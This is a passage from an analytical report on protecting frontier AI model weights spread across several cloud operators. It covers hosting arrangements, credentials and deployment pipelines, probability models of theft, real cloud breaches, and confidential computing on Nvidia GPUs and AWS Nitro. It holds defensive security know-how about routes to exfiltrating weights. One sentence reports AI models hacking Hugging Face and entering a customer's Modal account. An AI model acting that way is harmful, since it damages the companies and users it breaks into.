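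Anthropic operates the Claude service in Microsoft Foundry, although the arrangement looks the same to customers. They can choose between a version on Azure's machines and one on "Anthropic infrastructure". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the Azure version offers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so Foundry customers' requests to Fable or Mythos go to Anthropic infrastructure. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that, for the models Azure hosts, its machines handle everything from receiving the request to the GPU calculation. The weights of those models must therefore be on Azure's machines. Anthropic does not say whether Microsoft's staff can access them.

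The cloud provider named on a customer's bill therefore doesn't reliably show where the weights are. AWS sells a second Claude service, Claude Platform on AWS, that Anthropic operates and that processes data outside AWS's boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Google Cloud likewise offers an "Anthropic managed" version alongside its own. Since Anthropic owns little of its equipment, "Anthropic infrastructure" will usually be in a building that another operator runs.

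#### A partner holds a license to the model

Microsoft can use OpenAI's models in its own products, as Foley notes it did with Azure OpenAI. A licensee that runs a model itself needs the weights, and it decides which of its employees may load or update them. OpenAI's internal approval system would not cover a copy that Microsoft administered. It is unclear how closely this matches the real arrangement, because Foley reports the license's terms on dates, exclusivity and payments, but not on where Microsoft may keep the weights or who may read them.

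#### A site is built for one lab

OpenAI's Stargate team designs the hardware, networks, storage and cluster operations for its new data centers, according to OpenAI's *Systems Engineer (Network / Storage / Systems)*. A lab in this position can decide much more than an ordinary tenant and shares the site with no other customers, but the partner's employees may still guard the building and replace broken parts. In its security approach for sites in partner countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval and says it will enforce this with monitoring and audits. An approval requirement alone does not stop a technician from opening a server without permission.

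### Why each kind of chip adds code

Software written for Nvidia GPUs will not run on Trainium or Google's TPUs because the chips use different instructions, arrange memory differently and exchange data over different connections. Each type of chip needs its own drivers, libraries for moving data between chips, and a compiler that translates the model's operations into the chip's instructions. Engineers also write kernels, which are short programs tuned to run heavy calculations, such as matrix multiplication, as fast as possible on a particular chip.

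Much of this code handles readable weights, and the rest runs close to them. The weight files may also need to change, because engineers divide a model among chips in a pattern that suits the hardware and may convert its numbers to a more compact format. A lab can therefore end up storing several versions of the same model.

In 2025, a hidden bug in Google's TPU compiler affected answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, InfoQ (2025) reported. Anthropic said it held all its platforms to strict standards of equivalence, even though each needed its own optimizations. The bug did not expose any weights, but it was in an operator's code that the model's calculations depend on. Anthropic had a visible symptom to investigate, whereas a flaw that leaked data while leaving the answers correct could last much longer.

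OpenAI is taking on more of this work as it adds new chips. *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* (Belkhit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Trainium order covers Trainium3 and Trainium4. TensorWave's machines will use AMD chips. To avoid adapting everything by hand, OpenAI is building a system that generates candidate kernels, runs them on the target hardware, checks their answers and measures their speed. Part of this system runs on partners' machines, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, GPT Infrastructure*. A test for correct answers might pass a kernel that calculates correctly but also copies what it reads, so the kernels have to go through separate security checks.

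### Accounts, keys and trust links

An attacker with a valid credential may not need to exploit a flaw in any of this software. Staff accounts are the most familiar credentials. In 2024 OpenAI's employees signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which could flag unusual logins. OpenAI's own program, AccessManager, then controlled what each person could access. The company used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions, which people then checked.

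A cloud can also assign an identity to a program and supply it with short-lived tokens. A server that runs a model has to fetch the weights and use the key without waiting for a person, for instance when it restarts at night, so its identity needs permission to do both. An attacker who takes over the server can use the same permissions.

Managing these identities across several clouds is substantial work. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* role includes issuing and replacing credentials across its "multi-cloud environments". The company prefers applicants who know tools such as SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs the same kind of identity wherever they run.

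Permission to use an encryption key gives nearly the same access as holding the key. Administrators who can change the key service's rules therefore matter too, because one who has no right to read the weights may still be able to grant that right to another account.

Deployment pipelines, which automatically test new code and install it on running machines, are easy to overlook because they may have no permission to read weights. But if an attacker gets a harmful change into the code that runs the model, the pipeline will deliver it to servers that already hold readable weights. OpenAI limited who could start its infrastructure pipelines and required several people to approve changes before deployment.

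Support access is less frequent. Anthropic's cloud engineers work with the operators' engineers to fix problems, which sometimes requires temporary permissions or diagnostic files. A common diagnostic file, the memory dump, records what was in a machine's memory when it failed. A dump from a server running a model could contain part of the weights.

A trust link lets one cloud accept identities from another. Suppose a program on AWS has to copy a model into Google Cloud. The program obtains a signed token that proves its AWS identity and presents it to Google. Google checks the signature, compares the identity with a rule that the lab has written, and issues a temporary Google credential. This is safer than storing a permanent Google password in a file, because anyone who found the password could use it for as long as it worked. However, anyone who can take on the program's AWS identity can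 also get into Google Cloud, with whatever permissions the rule allows.

Some links between clouds and labs are much less dangerous because they let customers send prompts to a model but give no access to the storage that holds its weights. For example, customers of Claude Platform on AWS sign in with their AWS identities, and customers of the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud sign in with their Google identities.

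### Where separate perimeters join

A lab's own systems can connect its copies of the weights at AWS and Google, even though the two companies employ different guards and run different control planes.

Deployment is the best-documented connection. Anthropic uses its own inference server (the program that runs the model and answers requests) on several clouds. Its job advertisement for a *Staff + Sr. Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Launch Engineering* describes a team that tests every change to this server and ships new models to the clouds "in lockstep" with Anthropic's own service. In another advertisement, Anthropic says it aims to make deployment "continuous and unattended" across GPUs, TPUs and Trainium.

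A harmful change to shared code would be far more useful to an attacker than a break-in at one operator. Once approved, the change could reach every cloud that runs the code, and it would run where the weights are readable. Signed updates, like those Mantle requires, offer limited protection because a signature proves only that the right people or systems approved the code, and they may have missed the harmful change. The attacker would still have to get the weights out of at least one data center.

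A storage system like OpenAI's federation layer could join perimeters in a similar way if one account can read from every store behind it. A central identity service could also join them. For example, if a lab's staff sign in to AWS and Google Cloud through Microsoft's identity service, a serious breach of that service could expose the lab's systems on all three companies' clouds. Whether OpenAI has this arrangement is not public, but it used Microsoft's Entra ID in 2024, which shows that an operator can also check a lab's logins.

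Labs have good reasons to centralize. With one identity system, a security team can cancel a stolen credential everywhere at once, and with one storage system it can track every copy of the weights. A lab that ran everything separately at each operator would need more specialists and would probably make more configuration mistakes. It could keep the central system but limit what any one account or approval can reach, so that a change needs separate approval before it goes to each operator. This would slow launches, which Anthropic is trying to speed up.

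### Counting copies and counting perimeters

The number of copies is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose a lab uses 6 operators, each operator runs the model in 5 regions, and each region has 40 replicas. A replica is one complete running copy, often spread over many chips. The lab then has 6 × 5 × 40 = 1,200 copies in memory, plus at least 30 in regional storage, but only 7 security perimeters, one for each operator and one for the lab itself.

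| Hypothetical change | Copies in memory | Perimeters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,200 | 7 |
| Lab doubles the replicas in every region | 2,400 | 7 |
| Lab adds a seventh operator with a single replica | 1,201 | 8 |
| Lab moves all its replicas to four of the six operators | 1,200 | 5 |

The 40 replicas in a region probably load the same file and run the same software, often with the same machine identity. An attacker who can read the weights from one replica can usually read them from the others, but doesn't need to. Doubling the number of replicas gives the attacker very few new options. The single replica at a seventh operator adds a new security perimeter, which might be weaker than the others.

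The number of copies still matters for some attacks. More machines mean more hardware that someone could steal or discard without wiping. There can also be more copies than the lab planned, because AWS makes a private copy of a model when a customer tunes it on Bedrock.

Counting only perimeters also hides differences between an operator's regions. AWS offers a version of its OpenAI service that keeps GPT-5.6 requests within two Indian regions, according to AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS needs the weights in India to answer those requests there, and the staff and law differ from those at its American sites. The count of 7 also leaves out any company that an operator rents from.

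The count also doesn't measure how separate the perimeters are. If the hypothetical lab's pipeline can install code at all 6 operators, an attacker who gains control of the pipeline may not have to break into any of the operators.

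## How the chance of theft changes as operators are added

A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, so a lab that keeps copies with several operators keeps its secret only if every one of them does. Write p_i for the chance that operator i leaks the weights within a year. That operator gets through the year safely with a chance of 1 − p_i. If the operators fail independently of each other, the chance that all n of them get through safely is the product of those numbers, and the chance of a theft is whatever remains:

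P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Nobody has measured these chances, so the 2% annual risk per operator used here is only an illustration. At that rate, a lab with one operator has a 2% chance of theft per year, and a lab with eight has a 14.9% chance. (Adding the eight risks gives 16%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which more than one operator leaks.) Over five years, the chances rise to 9.6% with one operator and 55% with eight.

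One careless operator makes a large difference. If seven operators each have a 2% chance of theft and the eighth has a 10% chance, the total chance is 21.9%. Dropping the eighth would cut that to 13.2%, while dropping one of the others would only cut it to 20.3%. A lab that wanted eight operators to be as safe as one operator at 2% would need to reduce each one's chance to about 0.25%.

The lab's own perimeter adds another factor to the formula and is the most obvious reason to doubt that the operators fail independently.

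### When operators share a weakness

If an attacker takes over a lab's deployment pipeline, the copies at every operator are at risk together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it is to split each operator's risk in two. Let c be the yearly chance of a failure that opens all the operators at once, and q the chance that any one operator fails for reasons of its own. Then:

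P(theft) = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

With c and q both at 1%, one operator gives a total of 2.0%, as before, but eight give only 8.6%.

| Number of operators | 2% each, independent | One at 10%, the rest at 2% | 1% shared, plus 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 21.9% | 8.6% |

Sharing a weakness lowers the total chance of theft only when each operator's overall risk stays the same. It does so because a thief who already has one copy of the weights gains little from seven more. If the operators shared the entire 2% risk, eight of them would be no riskier than one. In practice, a lab that links its operators may add a new shared risk to the old separate ones, which would raise the total.

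When risks are small and a fraction s of one operator's risk is shared, going from one operator to n multiplies the lab's risk by roughly s + n(1 − s). With half the risk shared and eight operators, the multiplier is 4.5, close to the exact figure of 4.3. Because the formula doesn't depend on p, a lab with some idea of s can estimate how much adding operators increases its risk without knowing how large that risk was to begin with.

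### Attackers who choose their target

Attackers choose their targets, but the formula treats theft as something that happens to each operator at its own rate, as fires do. If an attacker can make only one serious attempt a year and knows which operator is weakest, the lab's risk is just the largest p_i. Eight operators at 2% each are then no riskier than one, and if one of the eight is at 10% instead, the total risk is 10% rather than the 21.9% the formula gives.

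Adding operators still tends to raise the largest p_i, because any new operator might be weak. Suppose nine in ten operators have a 2% chance of theft, one in ten has a 10% chance, and the lab can't tell them apart when it signs the contract. With one operator, the lab's average risk is 2.8%. With eight, it has a 57% chance of hiring at least one weak operator, and its average risk from this attacker rises to 6.6%.

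An attacker who doesn't know which operator is weakest has to spread its effort. If the chance of success is proportional to effort, then effort that gives a 2% chance at one operator gives 0.25% at each of eight when split evenly, and the total chance stays at about 2%. But the first efforts probably achieve the most, since known software flaws and deceptive emails take little effort to try everywhere. If the chance grew with the square root of effort, the same split would give a total chance of about 5.5%.

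The assumption of a fixed budget fits criminals better than top-priority state operations (OC5), which could attack every operator at full effort and bring the total chance of theft back toward 14.9%. Several states might also attack different operators in the same year. The number of operators therefore matters most against the attackers SL5 is supposed to stop.

### Why operators may not do enough

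Economists have studied a similar problem since *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described shared goods whose quality depends on the smallest or the largest contribution rather than on the sum. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) applied the idea to computer systems, using city walls as an example. Only the least careful builder's effort counts if a wall's weakest point decides whether it holds, but if there are several walls and only the highest matters, only the most careful builder's effort counts. Keeping weights secret at several operators is close to the weakest-link case, while keeping the model online is closer to the best-shot case, since one working site can be enough.

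In Varian's model, each party chooses how much effort to put into security, and parties can differ in what a unit of effort costs them and how much they gain if the system stays secure. In the weakest-link case, the chance that it stays secure depends only on the lowest effort any party makes. No party gains by making more effort than the least careful one, so everyone's effort settles at or below the level preferred by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. When costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs, and Varian concludes that the system becomes less reliable as it grows.

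Varian also finds that the number of parties makes no difference if they are all identical. This result differs from the 14.9% because the two models treat chance differently. In Varian's model, the smallest effort by any party determines the odds for the whole system, so eight parties making equal effort are as safe as one. The probability formula gives each operator a separate chance of a bad hire or an undiscovered bug, which equal effort does not remove. A lab with eight equally careful operators would therefore have no weakest operator, but it would still face these separate risks at each one.

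The prediction that operators will lower their security to match the weakest operator fits some security measures better than others. AWS has millions of other customers to protect and won't weaken its virtualization layer because a small GPU cloud is careless with the same lab's model. But it has less reason to pay for protections that only this lab needs, such as extra guards around its machines, if the weights could leak elsewhere anyway. An operator also has less to lose from a theft than the lab does, since it might lose a contract and some of its reputation, while the lab loses its main asset.

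Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, making one party pay for every failure doesn't generally lead to the right amount of care, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to be careful. A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell short of a required level of care, works better. That would be a reason for a lab to write specific security measures into each operator's contract rather than rely on a large penalty after a leak.

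Varian then adds an attacker. If security costs the defender less, relative to its stake, than attacking costs the attacker relative to its own, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If security costs the defender relatively more, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps attacking. An operator facing states that badly want a model's weights could well be in the second position, especially if it has only a modest stake in keeping them secret.

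### One security team and several clouds

A lab's own security staff affect every p_i, and each new operator gives them more to learn and watch. If spreading the team over eight operators raised the risk at each from 2% to 3%, the overall chance of theft would be 21.6% instead of 14.9%.

Official guidance supports the direction of this effect, but not its size. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Account for Complexities Introduced by Hybrid Cloud and Multi-Cloud Environments* (2024) that organizations often end up with separate teams that each know one cloud, and that the resulting differences in configuration can leave gaps for attackers. Access rules are a particular problem because each vendor defines permissions differently. Rules written for one cloud usually don't carry over to another, and staff may overlook a permission that is too generous. Many organizations also lack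 the people to monitor several clouds at once, especially the traffic between them. The NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) adds that vendors implement security features differently and advises customers to recheck their controls as they move data into a new cloud.

The agency wrote for organizations in general, and a frontier lab can afford more specialists than most. But hiring them takes time, and Anthropic added several operators within about a year.

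Much of the NSA's advice is to centralize by setting up machines on all clouds from one place, defining access rules uniformly and collecting all the logs together. But the agency also points out that a cloud-based identity service can become a single point of failure for all of an organization's accounts.

Suppose central tools cut the annual risk at each of eight operators from 2% to 1%. In the model, the total falls from 14.9% to 7.7%, but a shared risk of about 7.8% a year from the tools themselves would cancel the gain. With two operators, a shared risk of 2.0% would cancel it. Centralizing therefore makes more sense the more operators a lab has, provided the lab protects the central tools much better than anything else.

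### Replacing an operator, or requiring two breaches

A new operator can lower the total chance of theft if it replaces a worse one. If a lab has one operator with a 10% chance of theft and another with a 2% chance, the total is 11.8%. Adding a third at 1% raises the total to 12.7%, even though the new operator is the safest of the three. The total stays at 12.7% until the lab deletes its weights from the first operator and revokes that operator's access, which lowers it to 3.0%.

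Adding operators lowers the chance of theft if a thief has to breach all of them to get anything useful, for example because one holds the encrypted weights and another holds the key. If two operators each have an independent 2% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance that both are breached that year is 0.02², or 0.04%, a fiftieth of the risk with one operator. Requiring a third such breach would cut it to 0.0008%.

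The benefit depends on a thief needing the pieces from *every* operator. If a lab spread a model over eight operators so that any two pieces were enough to reconstruct it, the chance that at least two operators leaked would be about 1.0%. That is lower than the 2% chance for a single operator, but 25 times the chance when the model is split between two operators and a thief needs both pieces.

The benefit of requiring two breaches also depends heavily on the operators failing independently. In the earlier case, where each operator has a 1% risk of its own and they share another 1%, the chance that both of two operators fail is 1.01%, again about 25 times the figure for independent failures. A shared weakness is no worse than a separate one of the same size when one breach is enough for theft, but it defeats a design meant to require two. For this reason, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart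 and colleagues calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on the links between sites.

People may also relax when they know someone else is guarding the same thing. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that a system with more redundancy can become less reliable for this reason. But people would have to relax a lot to cancel the benefit here. If the risk at each of two independent operators rose to 5%, the combined risk would still be only 0.25%, and both would have to exceed about 14% before the pair became worse than one operator at 2%.

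### What cloud breaches can and cannot measure

The well-known cloud breaches and flaws of 2023 to 2026 do not provide a measured p_i for the theft of weights. In the confirmed breaches, attackers are known to have taken emails, credentials and customer data. In other cases, researchers found a flaw that nobody is known to have used. Estimating a yearly rate from these cases would require knowing how many operators held valuable weights, for how long, and how many thefts went unnoticed. RAND's feasibility scores do not provide a measured rate either, because they average experts' opinions rather than count thefts.

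A record without thefts would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. If labs had used ten operators for two years without a theft, and would certainly have noticed one, the record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14% per operator at the 95% confidence level.

The cases are more useful as evidence about s, the part of the risk that operators share.

### One stolen key at Microsoft

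In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China, known as Storm-0558, began reading email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

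The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to mark login tokens as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The old key was also far more powerful than it should have been, because Microsoft had given its software one place to look up the keys for both consumer and business accounts without making sure that all the software could tell the two kinds of key apart. Together, these failures let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

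A single failure therefore removed nearly all the separation between customers of the same operator. If the key also worked for storage, a lab that spread its weights over several regions of one cloud would not be protected from such a failure. The known thefts involved only email, but the security company Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many other types of applications.

The findings give more support to independence across operators. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large clouds had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google records many of the tokens it issues, so it can reject one it never made. AWS derives narrowly limited signing keys and ties each signature to a specific action, and Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. One stolen key would probably have given access to much less at any of them. The findings also suggest that p_i differs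 among operators, including among the largest.

However, the same attackers may target every provider. Investigators connected Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, which supplied login codes to tens of millions of people. Even if differences in design prevent one key from opening every cloud, a patient group can still try each cloud in turn.

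The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium license. Nine months later, after considering 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It suspected a link to a 2021 break-in, in which the group got into its corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer at a company Microsoft had recently bought. There is no direct evidence for the link, but the earlier break-in shows a risk for any operator that is expanding quickly, because attackers can get in through the staff and equipment it acquires.

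### Flaws that reach beyond one operator

In July 2025 Mollema found a flaw with an even wider reach in Entra ID, Microsoft's separate identity service for organizations. According to *One Token to rule them all*, the service did not properly check which customer a certain kind of internal token came from. An attacker could have used this to become an administrator for almost any organization using Entra ID. Such an administrator can take control of the organization's Azure resources, including the permissions on stored files.

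The flaw could also have given an attacker a way into AWS or Google Cloud at any lab whose staff signed in there through Entra ID. No customer setting would have blocked the attack, and an attacker who only read directory information would have left no trace in the customer's logs.

Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign that anyone had abused it, so the flaw is evidence of a possible common-cause failure but not of a theft. Mollema thought Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions for particular governments or countries, probably could not be reached from the public cloud because they use their own signing keys. If so, an operator can create real separation within its own company, though customers of the same national cloud may still have been exposed to each other.

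A flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit the same year is better evidence that different operators can fail for the same reason. The toolkit helps programs use GPUs inside containers, which keep programs apart on a shared machine. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that major clouds often use the toolkit for AI services they manage. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to escape from a container, take over the whole machine and steal other customers' AI models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Wiz, which found it, called it a systemic risk to the AI ecosystem in *NVIDIAScape*.

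This case comes closest to the theft of weights, but it would not have exposed every lab. The attacker's container had to run on the same machine as the model. A lab that rents whole machines does not share them with other customers, and Wiz advises clouds to separate customers with a stronger barrier than containers, such as virtualization. Machines with Trainium chips or TPUs presumably did not need Nvidia's toolkit. Using several kinds of chip may therefore reduce the part of a lab's risk that its operators share, but it also gives the lab more code to secure.

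Even when operators share a flaw, some stay vulnerable longer than others. Nvidia released one patch, but each operator had to install it, so a lab with copies of its weights at many operators stayed exposed until the slowest had finished.

### The dispute over Oracle

In March 2025 someone offered nearly 6 million records for sale and said they came from the login servers of Oracle's cloud. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, said in a *Cybersecurity Alert* that the records included encrypted passwords and key files. The seller also published a list of 140,000 affected domains. Oracle denied that anyone had broken into Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its main cloud platform. In customer notices quoted by SecurityWeek, it admitted only that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers that were never part of the platform.

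Both accounts could be partly true, since an old login server can be outside the current platform and still hold information about that platform's customers. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, said the scope was unconfirmed and told organizations to act as if credentials might be at risk. It was especially concerned about passwords and keys that people reuse on unrelated systems or write into scripts, where they are hard to find and may keep working for years.

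That warning matters more for a lab with several operators than for a lab with one. If an engineer has put the same secret into scripts for two clouds, a leak at either one can give an attacker access to both, however well the clouds are separated. The dispute is also a reason to be cautious about any estimate of p_i. More than two weeks after the sale became public, Oracle's customers were still getting their first written explanation, and outsiders disagreed about whether the incident counted as a breach of Oracle's cloud.

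### Specialist clouds in 2026

Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list breaches within a few weeks in autumn 2026 at two smaller AI infrastructure companies, Lightning AI (a development platform) and Fireworks AI (which runs models for other companies), and at the US Air Force's Cloud One. They also list a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a program that many developers use to send requests to several AI providers. Credentials for sending requests don't normally give access to weights, but LiteLLM is another example of a component that many separate companies rely on.

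Intruders were active for 16 days at Brev, Nvidia's service for setting up rented GPU machines, and may have obtained the keys to customers' machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The investigation found no evidence that anyone misused the keys. An attacker may also get in through a customer's account. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that hacked the startup Hugging Face in July also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal.

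The Fireworks case is the most instructive for a lab with many operators. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. In the first, a criminal group took billing information and the keys and tokens that let people and programs into other systems. In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, they used that access to run their own program on the machines. They took internal data, datasets and other AI-related material, which may or may not have included models. The damage spread to Fireworks' customers, including Notion, Uber and the coding company Cursor.

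The data of those Fireworks customers also depended on a cloud provider that Fireworks had chosen. A lab can be in the same position if one of its operators rents capacity from another company. That operator's p_i then includes the risk at its supplier, and if two of the lab's operators rent from the same supplier, one break-in there could expose the weights at both.

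## Whether an operator can be shut out of weights it hosts

A break-in at an operator or one of its suppliers would matter much less if the operator's machines could run a model without letting anyone read its weights. Confidential computing aims to make this possible. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. It also turns off the debugging tools that normally let an administrator watch a program run.

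*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, gives a detailed reference design for protecting weights this way. It lists many ways the design could fail, and it does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage, as an operator does from the start.

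### From attestation to decryption

In this design, the weights stay encrypted until the hardware has proved which software it is running:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores the file with the operator. It keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The operator starts an enclave that contains a program for loading and running models. As it starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the program and the software beneath it. Any change to the software would change the fingerprints.
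3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match software the lab has approved.
5. If both checks pass, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
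6. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The operator's software carries all messages between the enclave and the key service, but it cannot read the key in step 5 because the private key never leaves the enclave. The loading program contains no secrets, so the operator can inspect its code. The same program can load many models, so the lab should rarely have to approve a new version.

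The most convenient place to store the key is the operator's own key service, which may already be able to check the operator's enclaves. But anyone who can change or bypass that service's rules, including the operator, could then decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave.

A lab can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, possibly at another operator. It then has to secure a connection over an outside network and write its own software for checking attestations, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is easy to get wrong. A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never exists outside protected hardware. RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5. This setup is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they restarted.

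### What the lab still has to trust

A valid attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Everything inside the enclave could reach the readable weights, including the Linux kernel and general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch. A bug in any of them could leak the weights through the enclave's ordinary connection to the host.

The lab also has to trust whoever turned the source code into the running program. If the operator built the program alone, it could have added a hidden function that copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the lab and the operator each build the program from the same source and compare the results. This works only if every stage of the build produces identical output each time, which takes some engineering.

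Old versions of an enclave program are another risk. If the lab retires a version because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its fingerprint from the approved list, an attacker could start that version, pass the attestation check, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. A lab with several operators has to remove each retired fingerprint on several platforms.

All the software protections depend on the chipmaker and its signing keys. Anyone who obtains a key that the lab accepts as proof of genuine hardware can sign a false attestation. The lab also relies on the chipmaker to build the isolation correctly and keep tampered parts out of its supply chain.

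The design covers only inference. A lab usually trains its models on an operator's machines too, and unless training also takes place in enclaves, the weights are readable there before the lab encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that a lab that cannot train inside enclaves secure the training servers as well as it can and destroy the unencrypted weights once it has prepared the protected copy. If the lab keeps a readable copy for its researchers, it still has to protect that copy.

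### How Nvidia extends the enclave to its GPUs

A large model needs protected accelerators as well as a protected CPU, because the accelerators do most of the calculation. Nvidia added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the server also needs an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, features that turn a whole virtual machine into an enclave.

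The weights pass through that virtual machine, whose software encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in ordinary memory, where the operator can see only the encrypted version. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Newer equipment can encrypt the link between the CPU and GPU instead, if both chips support it, which avoids the extra copy in ordinary memory.

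*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on making models harder to steal from GPU memory, explains that Nvidia's hardware controls which code may read this memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them at every access would slow the model too much. The protection therefore works only if the access rules hold and nobody can reach the memory chips directly.

Each GPU also has an identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacturing. The GPU uses a second key, derived from the chip's secret and its firmware, to sign a report with 64 measurements of its software and settings. A program in the protected virtual machine compares these measurements with Nvidia's reference values and checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates involved have been revoked. A lab can therefore check that a GPU is in the state Nvidia intended, but it has to trust Nvidia that this state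 is secure.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to check more of the system from outside. They tested an H100 by recording the traffic between Nvidia's driver and the chip, and they pieced together much of the design from patents because Nvidia has published few specifications. They also scanned the GPU's control registers, the settings that software on the host can normally read. The share of register fields that returned values fell from 7.94% without protection to 0.02% with it. That left 1,042 readable fields, and Nvidia has not published what most of them do.

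The team also found some leaks. Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU but leaves much of the information about them readable, and an operator could alter some of it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of some memory transfers also reveals their size. These leaks exposed information about the GPU's activity rather than the weights, but the team could not assess the data path used by CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, because important parts of it are closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

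The team also stressed that the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The protected virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU gets them and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. Thiergart and colleagues point to the same dependence in Blackwell as a gap that chipmakers would have to close for SL5.

Large models run on many GPUs at once, so the links between GPUs also need protection. When Nvidia released a protected mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, it removed encryption from NVLink, its fast link between GPUs, to improve performance. *CloakLM* describes NVLink as encrypted within a protected group on both Hopper and Blackwell, but Nvidia's announcement is the better source for the eight-GPU Hopper servers. During inference, these links mostly carry intermediate results. Weights can also cross them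 when software loads or rearranges a model, and weights cross them constantly in some common training methods.

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia says the system is in full production. But a lab cannot add this encryption to machines it already rents, and a model or training run that spans several racks needs separate encryption for the network between the racks.

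Performance is less of an obstacle to confidential computing than it was. In tests with the open model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia measured only a small slowdown from turning it on. This is the manufacturer's own result for one model, but it suggests that labs could use the protection for inference without losing much speed.

### The Nitro review

AWS's promise that its staff cannot get into customers' machines rests on the design of Nitro, the general platform for the machines it rents out. Nitro combines dedicated cards that control the server, a security chip that checks the firmware at startup, and a very small virtualization layer. AWS staff who maintain a server can only send it commands from a fixed list, and AWS says none of them gives access to customer data.

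AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine these claims in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, concluded that the design fully supported all seven:

- No AWS employee can log in to the host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
- No employee can read customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
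- No employee can read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
- AWS logs every use of the commands.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

The reviewers also found no emergency procedure for bypassing these restrictions. Quotas limit how many machines one operator account can affect, so the reviewers judged that a malicious employee could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

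This is good evidence that AWS's design includes no way for its staff to read customers' data, but much weaker evidence that the finished product is free of mistakes. Redford and Kuan relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on documents AWS showed them, and did no hands-on testing. They said they could not vouch for the accuracy of that information or confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They also did not review the virtualization layer's code, the firmware, the Nitro cards or the physical security of the data centers.

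The review gives no assurance about later changes either, including policy changes that someone might force on AWS. This matters for a lab worried that a government or investor might pressure its operator. The review also predates AWS's release of Trainium2 and Trainium3.

### What each platform protects

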